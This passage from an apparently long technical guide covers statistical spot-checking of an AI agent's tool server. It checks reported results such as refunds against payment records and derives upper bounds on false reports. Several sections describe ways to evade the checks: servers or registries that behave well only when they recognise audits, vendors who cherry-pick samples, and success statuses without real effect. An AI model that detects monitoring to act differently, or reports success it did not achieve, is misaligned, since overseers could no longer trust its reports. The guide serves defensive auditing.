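If the server can detect, or its operators can predict, which calls the user will check, the sample shows only how well those calls go. Checked calls can get different treatment without any bad faith. A gateway might add a label to sampled calls that switches the server into a slower debugging mode, which waits for the payment company's confirmation. A vendor who knows that the checks always cover the first day of the month may have more staff on duty that day.

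The simplest protection is to sample only calls that the server has already answered. The reply is then in the log, so the server's operator can't improve it after learning which calls were chosen. An independent draw should also take place after the gateway has recorded the reply, using random numbers that the operator can neither see nor predict.

If the user sends the vendor a list of 300 order numbers and asks for help looking them up, the vendor can issue any missing refunds before the user looks. The list should therefore stay private until the checks are finished. Checking the refund dates also helps, because a refund that the payment company processed the day after the list went out does not make a three-week-old report of success true.

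Earlier researchers faced the same issue in volunteer computing, where members of the public lend their idle machines to a large calculation and some may return false results. One defence is to give each task to several volunteers and accept the answer on which enough of them agree, but this at least doubles the work. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* introduced spot-checking, which requires less computation. The coordinating computer checks a volunteer's result only with some probability, for example by handing out a task whose answer it already knows. When it finds a false result, it discards everything that volunteer has submitted and, if possible, bans the machine.

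Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives an approximate limit on the average share of false results that survive:

*f* / ((1 − *f*) · *q* · *n* · *e*)

Here *f* is the share of saboteurs among the volunteers, *q* the chance that the computer checks a given task, *n* the number of tasks each volunteer receives, and *e* about 2.718. If a fifth of the volunteers are saboteurs, each volunteer gets 50 tasks and the computer checks a tenth of them, the limit is about 1.8 percent. Without any checks, up to 20 percent of the results could be false. The calculation relies on the ban, and the limit rises to about 10 percent if saboteurs can leave after 20 tasks and return under a new name.

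Sarmenta's system also relies on volunteers being unable to recognise a check, since a saboteur who could would answer those tasks correctly and falsify the rest. A sample of past calls avoids that weakness because the server answered before anyone chose which calls to check. But Sarmenta's system can discard a false calculation and lose only some computer time, whereas the money from a refund made three weeks ago may be out of the shop's control. A user who finds a divergence can at most check more of the server's past calls.

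Checking a storage company is closer to checking a tool server. A customer uploads a large file, deletes the local copy, and later wants to know whether the company still has all of it. Downloading the whole file would answer the question but use a lot of bandwidth. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed checking a random set of the file's blocks instead. Before uploading, the customer computes a small tag for each block and stores the tags with the file. To check the file, the customer sends a random challenge that determines which blocks to test, and the company must compute a short proof from those blocks and their tags. The customer can verify the proof with a small amount of saved data.

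The company cannot prepare for the challenge, because the customer generates it only after the file is in storage. A longer version of the paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, shows that if a company has damaged 1 percent of a file's 10,000 blocks, a challenge covering 460 random blocks will expose the damage with a probability of more than 99 percent. In the paper's tests, sampling cut the time to verify a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 to 0.4 seconds. The tags let the customer recognize a correct answer from the day of the upload. A tool server's user has no such tags, so the shop has to find out from the payment company what the right state was.

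Sometimes the user cannot see the affected system, perhaps because the payment company will not share its records. The user can then make test calls whose true effect is visible from outside, such as a refund to the user's own card. Because the user chooses these calls before the server acts, they protect against evasion only if the server cannot tell them from ordinary ones. For the registry of agents described above, Laws and colleagues propose an auditor that carries out such test actions, and they warn that a registry that can recognise the auditor could behave correctly only during audits. They advise the auditor to use the same software and public interfaces as everyone else, avoid special accounts, imitate normal timing and network traffic, and vary both the schedule and the actions.

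A shop's test calls resemble real ones if an agent, not a test script, requests refunds of ordinary amounts on realistic orders at ordinary hours. The results still describe only the test calls. Ten successful refunds to the user's own card are little evidence about payments to foreign suppliers, so test calls supplement a random sample of real calls rather than replace it.

### Letting others verify the draw

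A user who checks a server for internal purposes can trust their own random number generator. But when a vendor samples its own server's calls and shows the result to a customer, the customer cannot tell whether the vendor drew one sample or drew many and kept the one that looked best.

Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol for this kind of dispute, which they call NoCherry. They have private test sets for AI models chiefly in mind, but it would work in the same way for a list of calls:

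1. The vendor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every log entry, including the reported result, with some secret random data mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents from the fingerprint.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints and registers it with several independent servers, which record the time. From then on the vendor cannot change an entry without detection.
3. A public randomness beacon, a network that publishes a new random number every three seconds, produces a value shortly afterwards. No single party controls this value or can predict it.
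4. A fixed formula turns the value and the list into a sample. The vendor has to reveal exactly those entries, and any that it fails to reveal count as failures.

Anyone can later repeat the calculation and confirm that the vendor revealed the right entries. Preparing 100,000 items takes about a fifth of a second on a laptop. The researchers have tested the protocol only on local machines, so its performance across a real network is unknown.

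Committing to the list is not enough, because the vendor could register several versions of it, for example in different orders, and each would yield a different sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a list of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which 100 are sampled. A single draw has a 35 percent chance of missing all ten bad items. A vendor who secretly makes five attempts and shows the best one has an 88 percent chance of getting a clean sample. The protocol therefore has the vendor and customer agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The customer also asks the servers directly what they registered. Otherwise the vendor could see an unfavourable sample, blame a technical fault and start again under another name.

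Few organizations will need all of this. They can get much of the benefit if the vendor emails the customer a cryptographic hash of the whole list on Monday and both agree to use Wednesday's national lottery numbers as the random seed. The customer then has to insist on using the first draw, whatever it shows.

Neither version can show that the list was complete to begin with, as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge. A vendor who deletes 500 awkward calls before computing the fingerprints will pass every cryptographic check. If those calls moved money, the customer can still find the gap by sampling refunds from the payment company's records and looking for them in the vendor's list. Calls that reported a refund but moved no money don't appear in those records, so the customer needs a gateway log that the vendor does not control.

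## Checking one sampled call against the real state

To check a sampled call, a person or program turns the reported result into a claim about the affected system, reads that system's state without going through the tool server, compares the two and records a verdict.

### One refund, from log entry to verdict

Suppose the draw picks a call from 13 October. According to the gateway log, an agent requested a $20 refund on order 1182 at 14:03:07, and the server returned "Refund of $20.00 issued for order 1182."

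The checker first has to restate "issued" as something they can look up. If the shop allows ten working days for a refund, the statement might read: "The payment company's live account shows exactly one refund from this call, for $20.00, to the card that paid for order 1182, completed by 27 October." Each part tests for a different fault. "Exactly one" would fail if the customer was refunded twice, and "live account" would fail if someone had left the server connected to the payment company's test system, where refunds look normal but move no money.

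On 28 October the checker signs in to the payment company's website with their own account and lists the refunds on that order. There are two completed refunds of $20 each, made at 14:03:09 and 14:03:41. Both came from the server's account, so no employee issued one by hand. The checker searches the gateway log for a second request and finds none. The server refunded the customer twice but reported one refund, so the call counts as a divergence, which the checker would have missed by checking only that a refund existed.

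The checker then records the log entry's number, the statement, the place and time of the lookup, a copy of what the system showed, and the verdict. The copy lets a colleague review the verdict after the payment company has deleted its history.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic verifier that keeps similar records. Each claim must give the location of its evidence, and the verifier rereads that location in a separate step before accepting the claim. Software compares exact values, a language model judges only matters of interpretation, and the verifier rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve.

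It also helps if the checker writes down what the system shows before seeing the server's reply. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products, reports that its labelling form showed people an AI judge's verdict, which biased their labels toward it. For refunds, the checker can be given a form with the order number and list every refund on that order. Software can then compare the list with the server's reply.

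### Routes that avoid the server

The check should share as little as possible with the server, because a shared fault can make the report and the check wrong in the same way. The table lists the routes from least to most independent.

| Route | What it shares with the server | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own read tool | Code, credentials and stored data | One fault can corrupt both the report and the check |
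| The payment company's website or API, with separate credentials | The payment company's records | Those records may be wrong |
| The database's change log | The database | It covers only that database |
| Snapshots before and after the call | The system they copy | They mix in changes by other people and programs |
| Confirmation from the recipient | Almost nothing | It is slow, and many people do not reply |

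The easiest way to check a call is with the server's own read tool, but a match there is only weak evidence that the reported result is correct. If the server marks an order as refunded in its stored copy and then fails to reach the payment company, the read tool will still return "refunded" from that copy. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that at least one of the server's two results is wrong.

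Separate credentials matter even when the checker queries the payment company directly. If the server holds a key to the company's test system, a checker who uses the same key will find the refund there and wrongly mark the call as correct.

For an address change, the best source is usually the log that the database software itself keeps of each change, including the old value, the new value, the time and the account responsible. Some applications also keep an audit table, but the server's own code fills it in, so it is another reported result. If the server reports an address change that didn't happen, it may record the same error in that table.

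Snapshots can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, such as a lost opt-out from advertising. However, someone has to take the first snapshot before the call, before anyone knows whether the call will be sampled. Nightly backups avoid this problem but combine a whole day's changes. A snapshot taken through the server's own read tool is not an independent check, because it is no more reliable than that tool.

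Sanayei and colleagues provide some evidence for comparing states. They planted faults in simulated personal-assistant tasks and scored each verifier by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. On writes that silently changed nothing, their own verifier and one that compares snapshots both scored a perfect 1.00. A verifier that had the full record of the agent's actions but not the final state scored −0.20, meaning it flagged a larger share of sound runs than of faulty ones. Another had access to both and still scored −0.10, so access helps only if the verifier compares the two. Across all 13 kinds of fault, the snapshot verifier scored only 0.08, but many of those faults concerned the agent's conduct, which a spot check of the server does not have to judge.

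Only the recipient can confirm that money reached a card or that a supplier received a payment. Customers who are missing money are probably more likely to reply, so the replies alone would overstate how often money goes missing. Asking recipients is best kept for a few expensive calls, and the payment company's records can be used for ordinary refunds.

### What a signed receipt proves

A tool receipt is a record of a call with a cryptographic signature that exposes later alterations. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a system in which the software running the agent signs a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and cryptographic fingerprints of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened. In a benchmark of 1,800 simulated scenarios, the system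 caught 94.2 percent of the references to invented calls.

The receipt, like a signed log entry, proves what the tool returned but not what it did. Basu explicitly says that the system does not protect against tools that return incorrect data. Of the answers the system labelled "Fully Verified", 1.3 percent were wrong, mostly because the tool's output was wrong.

In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how a genuine output can mislead. They collected 158 terminal commands that normally ask a question before acting, and ran them with nobody to answer. When the input was closed, 18 of 156 commands (11.5 percent) returned status 0, the usual sign of success, without doing what was requested. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing and `rm -i` left the files in place. A signed receipt for either command would be valid, because the command did return 0. The researchers found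 the failures by examining the system afterwards. They chose these commands because they ask questions, so 11.5 percent is not a failure rate for ordinary tool calls.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt, so that the agent's operator cannot invent or alter the record. The service also supplies the receipt's status, which is "success", "error" or "denied". If the tool server signs, the receipt is the same reported result with a signature attached. A receipt that the payment company signs for the request it received from the server is much stronger evidence, because that company's system moves the money. Figuera acknowledges that a service could still sign a false receipt, and that no services had adopted the scheme.

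*CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, signs the decision to allow a call before the tool runs, so its receipt cannot show that the action took place. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates a receipt's integrity from whether its evidence supports the claim. The paper's software rejected all 144 receipts with structural tampering, but a simple word-matching rule accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it.

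Receipts can still settle a dispute about what the server reported. If a vendor denies that its server confirmed the refund on order 1182, a signed reply shows that it did, and the payment company's records show whether the confirmation was true.

### Delays, overwrites and other writers

Besides looking too early, a checker can read an outdated copy of the data, as Mansoor and colleagues note. A lag of seconds hardly matters to a spot check weeks later, but an export from the payment company may be a day old when the checker opens it. The checker should therefore record both when the company produced the data and when the checker read it. If a check before the deadline finds no refund, the checker can repeat it after the deadline, which is safe as long as the check only reads data.

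Without a change history, it is harder to tell whether a later overwrite caused a mismatch. A checker who attributes every mismatch to a later change will never find a divergence, so mismatches that can't be checked against a history should count as unknown.

Later changes by other people or programs can also hide a false report. Suppose the server reports a refund that never happened, the customer complains, and an employee issues the $20 by hand the next day. The checker later finds one refund for the right amount on the right order. Only the time of the refund and the account that issued it show that it did not come from the agent's call. If employees and the server share an account, the checker may be unable to tell.

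Some effects leave too little evidence to check. A mail system's log can show that it accepted a message, but usually not that the customer received it. If a system keeps no history, a record the server deleted looks the same as one that never existed. The shop can make future calls easier to check by sending copies of emails to an archive mailbox and keeping deleted records for two months, but this won't help with past calls for which no system kept evidence.

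### Calls that nobody can check

Under paragraph .40 of the PCAOB standard, an auditor who cannot apply the planned test or a suitable alternative to a sampled item should consider why, and should ordinarily count the item as a deviation. The US government's audit office, the GAO, has the same rule in paragraph 450.20 of its June 2026 *Financial Audit Manual*. Under the manual, auditors also consider whether the reason for the missing evidence affects the risk of fraud.

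The rule can penalize a good server. Suppose 294 of the 300 sampled calls match and the checker cannot find records for the other six. At 95 percent confidence, the upper bound on the divergence rate is about 1 percent if the user leaves those six out and about 3.9 percent if the user counts them as divergences, although nobody has found a false report. The server could fail because the payment company deletes its records too soon.

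In one respect, the rule suits auditors better than it suits the shop. The GAO manual gives "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual" as an example of a deviation. In an audit, a missing document can itself be a sign that the company did not follow its procedure, whereas a missing refund record may result from a retention policy unrelated to the server.

The rule is still the right default, because the calls that went wrong may be among the unknowns. Excluding unknowns would also reward a vendor for making its server hard to check.

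Under the GAO manual, an auditor may not need to examine the remaining items if counting them all as deviations would leave the conclusion unchanged. Otherwise, the auditor should try another procedure, and count the items as deviations only if that fails too. For instance, the shop could look for the six refunds in its bank statements. It should publish the number of unknowns next to the number of confirmed divergences, so that readers can see how much of the bound comes from missing evidence.

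The manual allows an item to be replaced only when the test does not apply to it, such as a properly voided cheque in a test of payment approvals. The equivalent for the shop might be a practice-system call that was included in the list by mistake. A live refund with missing records does not qualify for replacement.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Even when the evidence exists, the check can be wrong. A checker may open the account of another customer with the same name, misread a time zone, or mistake an employee's refund for the server's. Auditors call this nonsampling risk. According to the PCAOB standard, good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That is difficult when divergences are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can exceed the divergence rate the user wants to measure.

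Sensitivity is the share of real divergences that the check flags. Specificity is the share of correct reports that it passes. Suppose the true divergence rate in the month's 40,000 calls is 0.5 percent, and the check has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. If the user applied it to every call, the expected results would be:

| | Check flags a divergence | Check finds a match | Total |
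|---|---|---|---|
| Real divergence | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct report | 398 | 39,402 | 39,800 |
| Total | 578 | 39,422 | 40,000 |

The check would give a divergence rate of 578 in 40,000, or 1.445 percent, almost three times the true rate. About 69 percent of the flagged calls would be false alarms, because the check would wrongly flag 1 percent of correct reports and there are so many of them.

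Better checkers have the same problem. The verifier that Sanayei and colleagues built detected 97 percent of planted faults and flagged 2 percent of sound runs. If those figures held for the shop's calls, it would flag about 2.5 percent of them, and four in five of those flags would be false. In a separate test, the verifier disagreed with human judgements 65 times. The researchers reviewed these disagreements and found that 62 concerned how to read a criterion rather than what the evidence showed. Clear written rules may therefore prevent more errors than better lookups.

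### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same arithmetic when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978. Let *p* be the true rate. The observed rate combines the real divergences that the check catches with its false alarms:

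observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005, the true rate of 0.5 percent. If a check flags real divergences and correct reports equally often, the denominator is zero and the observed rate contains no information about *p*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which applies the correction to AI models that grade other models, warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

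With a sample of 300 calls, the corrected rate can also be negative. Using the same check, the user would expect about four apparent divergences, three of them false alarms, but about one sample in five would contain two or fewer by chance. Two in 300 is 0.67 percent, less than the 1 percent expected from false alarms alone, so the formula gives a rate of −0.37 percent. The true rate cannot be negative, so this result shows only that the sample is too small for the correction to be precise.

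The user also has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, usually by running the check on calls whose true status is known. Edwards and colleagues show how much uncertainty this can add. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3 percent tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced the estimate to 2.4 percent. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that error came from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

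The shop would need far more known cases. If the specificity is about 99 percent, measuring it on 300 calls known to be correct gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, larger than the 0.5 percent divergence rate. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take about 9,900 such calls. Few users could justify that much work to interpret a sample of 300.

### Rechecking every apparent divergence

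Investigating each apparent divergence until the checker can confirm it or explain it away takes much less work. In the example, there would be about four to investigate, which would take perhaps an hour. Veterinary authorities do something similar when they test whether a region is free of a cattle disease. They usually assume that the surveillance programme as a whole has perfect specificity, because someone follows up every positive test (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). According to the review, this assumption may be unreasonable if the disease is common or nobody does confirmatory tests.

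Following up each alarm is also safer than subtracting the expected number of false ones. Suppose the user finds four apparent divergences, assumes three are false and accepts the server. If the specificity is really 99.9 percent, most of the four are probably genuine. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* describes the same danger in disease control, where underestimating a test's specificity can lead officials to declare an infected region free of disease.

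The recheck needs its own safeguards, because it can only reduce the number of divergences. A second person should do it, preferably by a more independent route. That person should overturn the first verdict only after finding the specific mistake behind it, not on a guess such as "probably a later overwrite".

Rechecking alarms does not find divergences that the first check missed. If rechecking removes every false alarm in the example and keeps every real divergence, the expected rate falls from 1.445 to 0.45 percent, below the true 0.5 percent. Specificity is then 100 percent, so the Rogan–Gladen formula reduces to dividing the confirmed rate by the sensitivity, and 0.45 percent / 0.90 gives the true 0.5 percent.

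Rechecking some of the calls that passed is a poor way to measure the checker's sensitivity when divergences are rare. The expected number of missed divergences among the 300 sampled calls is 0.15, so a second look would usually find none. The user can instead plant known faults, for example by mixing 50 test cases with false reports into the checker's queue without identifying them. If the checker catches 45, the estimated sensitivity is 90 percent, though the true figure could plausibly be between 78 and 97 percent. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, because a checker who spots every missing refund may still overlook an address change on the wrong account.

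The more divergences a check misses, the less a clean result tells us about the true divergence rate. If the check finds no divergences in 300 calls, the upper bound on that rate at 95 percent confidence is about 1 percent if the check catches every divergence, 1.1 percent if it catches 90 percent of them, and 2 percent if it catches half.

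## From the sample to an upper bound on the divergence rate

Every upper bound so far comes from the same calculation, which assumes that the state checks are correct, that the user fixed the sample size beforehand, and that nobody stopped early after looking at partial results.

### No divergences in the sample

If a share *p* of calls diverge, a call picked at random matches with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks all match with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that 300 picks all match is 22 percent if the divergence rate is 0.5 percent, 4.9 percent if it is 1 percent, and 0.2 percent if it is 2 percent. A sample with no divergences is therefore much stronger evidence against a high rate than against a low one.

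The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample has probability *α*, which is 5 percent for a confidence level of 95 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = *α*

Taking the *n*-th root of both sides gives

*p* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

If 300 checks find no divergence, the upper bound on the divergence rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 percent. That is about 397 of the month's 40,000 calls. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is 1.5 percent.

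At 95 percent confidence, the upper bound is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". It works because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is then close to −*p*, which makes the bound close to −ln(*α*)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. With 30 clean checks, the rule gives 10 percent and the exact formula gives 9.5 percent. With 300, the two agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

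Auditors use the same arithmetic, though their standard does not state the formula. In paragraph .41, the PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent and finds no deviations in 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent is acceptably low. For this sample, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, just below the tolerable rate.

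*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the formula in a protocol for auditing AI research agents. The protocol tests whether other agents could match an agent's result without seeing the experiments it ran. It gives fresh agents the same starting information and counts how many reach the same score. Showing with 99 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of attempts would succeed takes 90 attempts without a success. In each of two audits based on real data, none of the 96 attempts succeeded, which gave an upper bound of 4.68 percent. At 95 percent confidence, 59 attempts would have been enough for the 5 percent bound, one fewer than in the PCAOB's example. Each attempt counts as one observation, even though it may involve many model calls and edits.

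### One or more divergences

If the sample contains *x* divergences, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample with *x* or fewer would have probability *α*. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. The equation adds up the probabilities of finding exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *x* divergences:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = *α*, summed over *k* = 0, …, *x*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* calls out of *n*. With no divergences only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the one above. Otherwise a computer has to solve it. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that the solution is a quantile of the beta distribution, which most statistical software can calculate:

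```python
from scipy.stats import beta

n, x, confidence = 300, 1, 0.95
upper = beta.ppf(confidence, x + 1, n - x)   # 0.0157
```

| Divergences in 300 calls | Rate in the sample | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Same bound in calls per month | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 400 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 630 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 830 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1,030 | 3.3% |

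The best single estimate of the divergence rate is the rate in the sample. The bound is higher because it allows for the chance that the sample contains unusually few divergences. The user compares the bound, not the estimate, with the tolerable rate, which is the highest divergence rate at which they would still rely on unchecked results. If the shop tolerates 2 percent, a sample with one divergence passes at 95 percent confidence, but a sample with two fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software trained by trial and error, applies the same rule. It keeps the confidence level, which accounts for chance in the sampling, separate from the tolerable rate, which depends on how much failure the user can accept.

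In the PCAOB's example, two or more deviations among the 60 items may make the risk unacceptably high. The bound would be at least 10.1 percent. The standard does not discuss a single deviation, but the formula gives a bound of 7.7 percent, which is already too high. If the true rate were 5 percent, about 19 percent of samples would contain one deviation or none, which is more than the 5 to 10 percent risk the standard suggests to auditors who want a number.

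The "plus or minus" formula in introductory textbooks is unsuitable here because it gives 0 plus or minus 0 for a clean sample. That would mean 300 checks had proved that the server never misreports.

Adding up separate bounds is also misleading. Suppose the server has four tools with 10,000 calls each, and the clean sample contains 75 calls to each. The bound for each tool is 3.9 percent, or about 390 calls. The four bounds add up to almost 1,570 calls, although the bound from the whole sample is only about 400. Each tool's bound allows for an unlucky sample from that tool, so the sum assumes unlucky samples from all four at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three for this, warning that pessimism compounds when people combine such bounds. A conclusion about the whole server should rest on one bound calculated from all 300 calls.

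### What 95 percent confidence means

A confidence level of 95 percent does not mean a 95 percent probability that this particular server's rate is below the bound. Suppose a company checks 300 calls on each of 1,000 servers. Unknown to the company, 900 of them diverge in 1.2 percent of calls and the other 100 never diverge. About 24 of the 900 will have clean samples by luck, and for those the company will calculate a bound of 1 percent, which is too low. Those 24 wrong bounds are 2.4 percent of the total, within the 5 percent that the confidence level allows. But only 124 servers have clean samples, including the 100 that never diverge, and the bound is wrong for 19 percent of those 124.

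How far to trust one clean result therefore depends on how common bad servers are, and the sample contains no information about that.

In this example the method fails for 2.7 percent of the faulty servers, not 5 percent. The number of divergences is a whole number, so the error rate usually can't equal *α* exactly. The Clopper–Pearson method keeps it at or below *α* for every possible divergence rate, which is why statisticians call the method "exact". Thulin compares it with approximate methods that give shorter intervals but fall short of the stated confidence at some divergence rates. A shop deciding whether to leave payments unchecked should accept the slightly higher Clopper–Pearson bound.

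### Why population size barely matters

The formulas above treat each pick as if the previous calls had gone back into the pool. A real sample never picks the same call twice, so the exact probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite population. If *D* of the *N* calls in the population diverge, the chance of a clean sample is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

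The upper bound is the largest *D* for which this probability is still at least *α*. For 300 clean checks out of 40,000 calls, that is 395 calls instead of 397. The difference is small because removing a few hundred calls hardly changes the proportion of divergent calls among the rest. If 400 calls diverge, the chance of picking one is 1 percent on the first draw and 1.008 percent after 299 matches.

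For the same reason, a busier server does not need a much larger sample. With 400,000 calls a month instead of 40,000, the bound from 300 clean checks would rise from 0.988 to 0.993 percent. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on sample size unless it is very small. But the percentage applies to ten times as many calls, so the busier server could have almost 4,000 divergences a month instead of almost 400.

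The hypergeometric formula matters when the sample is a large part of the population. Suppose the shop checks 60 of its 100 high-value calls and finds no divergences. The binomial formula gives an upper bound of 4.9 percent, but the hypergeometric formula gives a bound of three divergent calls in the 100. If the shop checks all 100, there is no sampling uncertainty, but the binomial formula would still give a bound of 3 percent. Using the binomial formula for a small population is safe, but it makes the server look worse than the evidence warrants. When the sample does contain divergences, software can solve the corresponding equation. In *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) trace that method to papers from 1973 and 1987 and offer a free program for two-sided intervals.

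### Calls that fail together

Multiplying 1 − *p* by itself 300 times is correct only if the outcome of one sampled call does not help predict another. With a simple random sample of calls, the hypergeometric bound on the month's rate holds no matter how the divergences cluster, because the calls are chosen at random.

The shop could save effort by drawing 30 sessions and checking all ten calls in each, but those 300 calls are more likely to miss divergences that cluster in a few sessions. Suppose 400 of the month's 40,000 calls diverge, a rate of 1 percent, because lost connections spoiled every call in 40 of the 4,000 sessions. A random sample of 30 sessions would miss all 40 about 74 percent of the time. If the 400 divergences were scattered at random, the same sample would miss them all only about 5 percent of the time.

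Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by its variance under simple random sampling. For equal groups of *m* calls, it is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

The intraclass correlation *ρ* is the share of total variation that lies between sessions. It is 0 if divergences occur independently and 1 if, in every session, either all calls diverge or none do. With ten sampled calls per session and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 calls then carry about as much information as 300 / 3.7 = 81 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0 to 3.6 percent, or about 1,450 calls. The zero-divergence bound grows by almost the full factor of 3.7 because it is inversely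 proportional to the sample size. An ordinary margin of error would grow only by the square root of 3.7, a factor of 1.9.

If sessions differ in length, the longer ones count for more, so Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces *m* with a size-weighted average, the sum of the squared session sizes divided by the number of calls. If half of the 30 sessions have five calls and half have fifteen, the ordinary average is still ten but the weighted average is 12.5. The design effect becomes 4.45 and the bound becomes 4.3 percent.

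These bounds are approximations because, as Noonan points out, an effective sample size matches the variance but is not an exact replacement for the real sample size in a guarantee. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula. She recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual count alongside one from a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. In that model, each session's divergence rate is drawn from a beta distribution. With 30 clean sessions of ten calls and a correlation of 0.3, the model gives a bound of 2.3 percent. But if a fault always spoiled exactly four calls in a session, the correlation would be about the same and the bound would be 3.8 percent. The figure of 3.6 percent is therefore near the cautious end of the bounds consistent with a correlation of 0.3.

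### Where the correlation comes from

The user can't tell from a clean sample how strongly divergences bunch together. To estimate *ρ*, the user divides the variation between sessions by the total variation, but in a sample with no divergences both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. A server with rare, scattered divergences and one whose divergences fill whole sessions could both produce the same 300 matches.

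Studies of other AI systems show how much the correlation can vary, though they don't show how a shop's refunds fail. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), researchers collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.077 for 360 agent runs on 36 facts, which gives a design effect of 1.69.

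The second study also shows how rough the design effect can be. When the researchers used it to widen a confidence interval for a difference between two rates, the interval included zero. When they instead repeatedly resampled whole facts from their data, the interval excluded zero, and they relied on that result. Resampling would not help a shop whose sampled sessions contain only matches, because every resample would also contain only matches.

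The user therefore has to estimate the correlation from other data, ideally from an earlier month when the same server had enough divergences to measure it. The correlation in a related quantity is a poor substitute. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions and found almost no correlation between the scores of questions about the same paragraph (−0.003). However, the correlation was 0.064 for whether a score exceeded a high cutoff. Similarly, a shop that finds no correlation in response times within a session cannot conclude that divergences are independent.

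Without a good estimate of how strongly calls within a session fail together, the user can assume the worst and treat each session as a single observation. Thirty clean sessions then give an upper bound of 9.5 percent. This bound holds whatever the correlation, but it is too high to be useful for most purposes.

A better solution is for the shop to draw 300 of the 4,000 sessions and check one random call from each. This makes *m* equal to 1, so the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation, and the bound returns to 1 percent. The checker then has to understand 300 tasks instead of 30, but this is usually worth it, since 81 calls from 81 different sessions would give the same 3.6 percent bound as 300 calls from 30 sessions, with about a quarter of the lookups.

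If the user samples one call per session and sessions differ in length, calls in longer sessions are less likely to be picked. A call in a session of thirty is a third as likely to be picked as a call in a session of ten. The user needs to either correct for this with weights or take a simple random sample of calls instead. If a sampled call diverges, it makes sense to check the rest of its session too. Those extra calls show whether divergences cluster, but they should not enter the count because the user did not pick them at random.

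A published safety evaluation shows how easy it is to lose track of what a rate counts. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But users receive responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the card. The developers collected five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among all 1,640.

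### Starting from a prior belief

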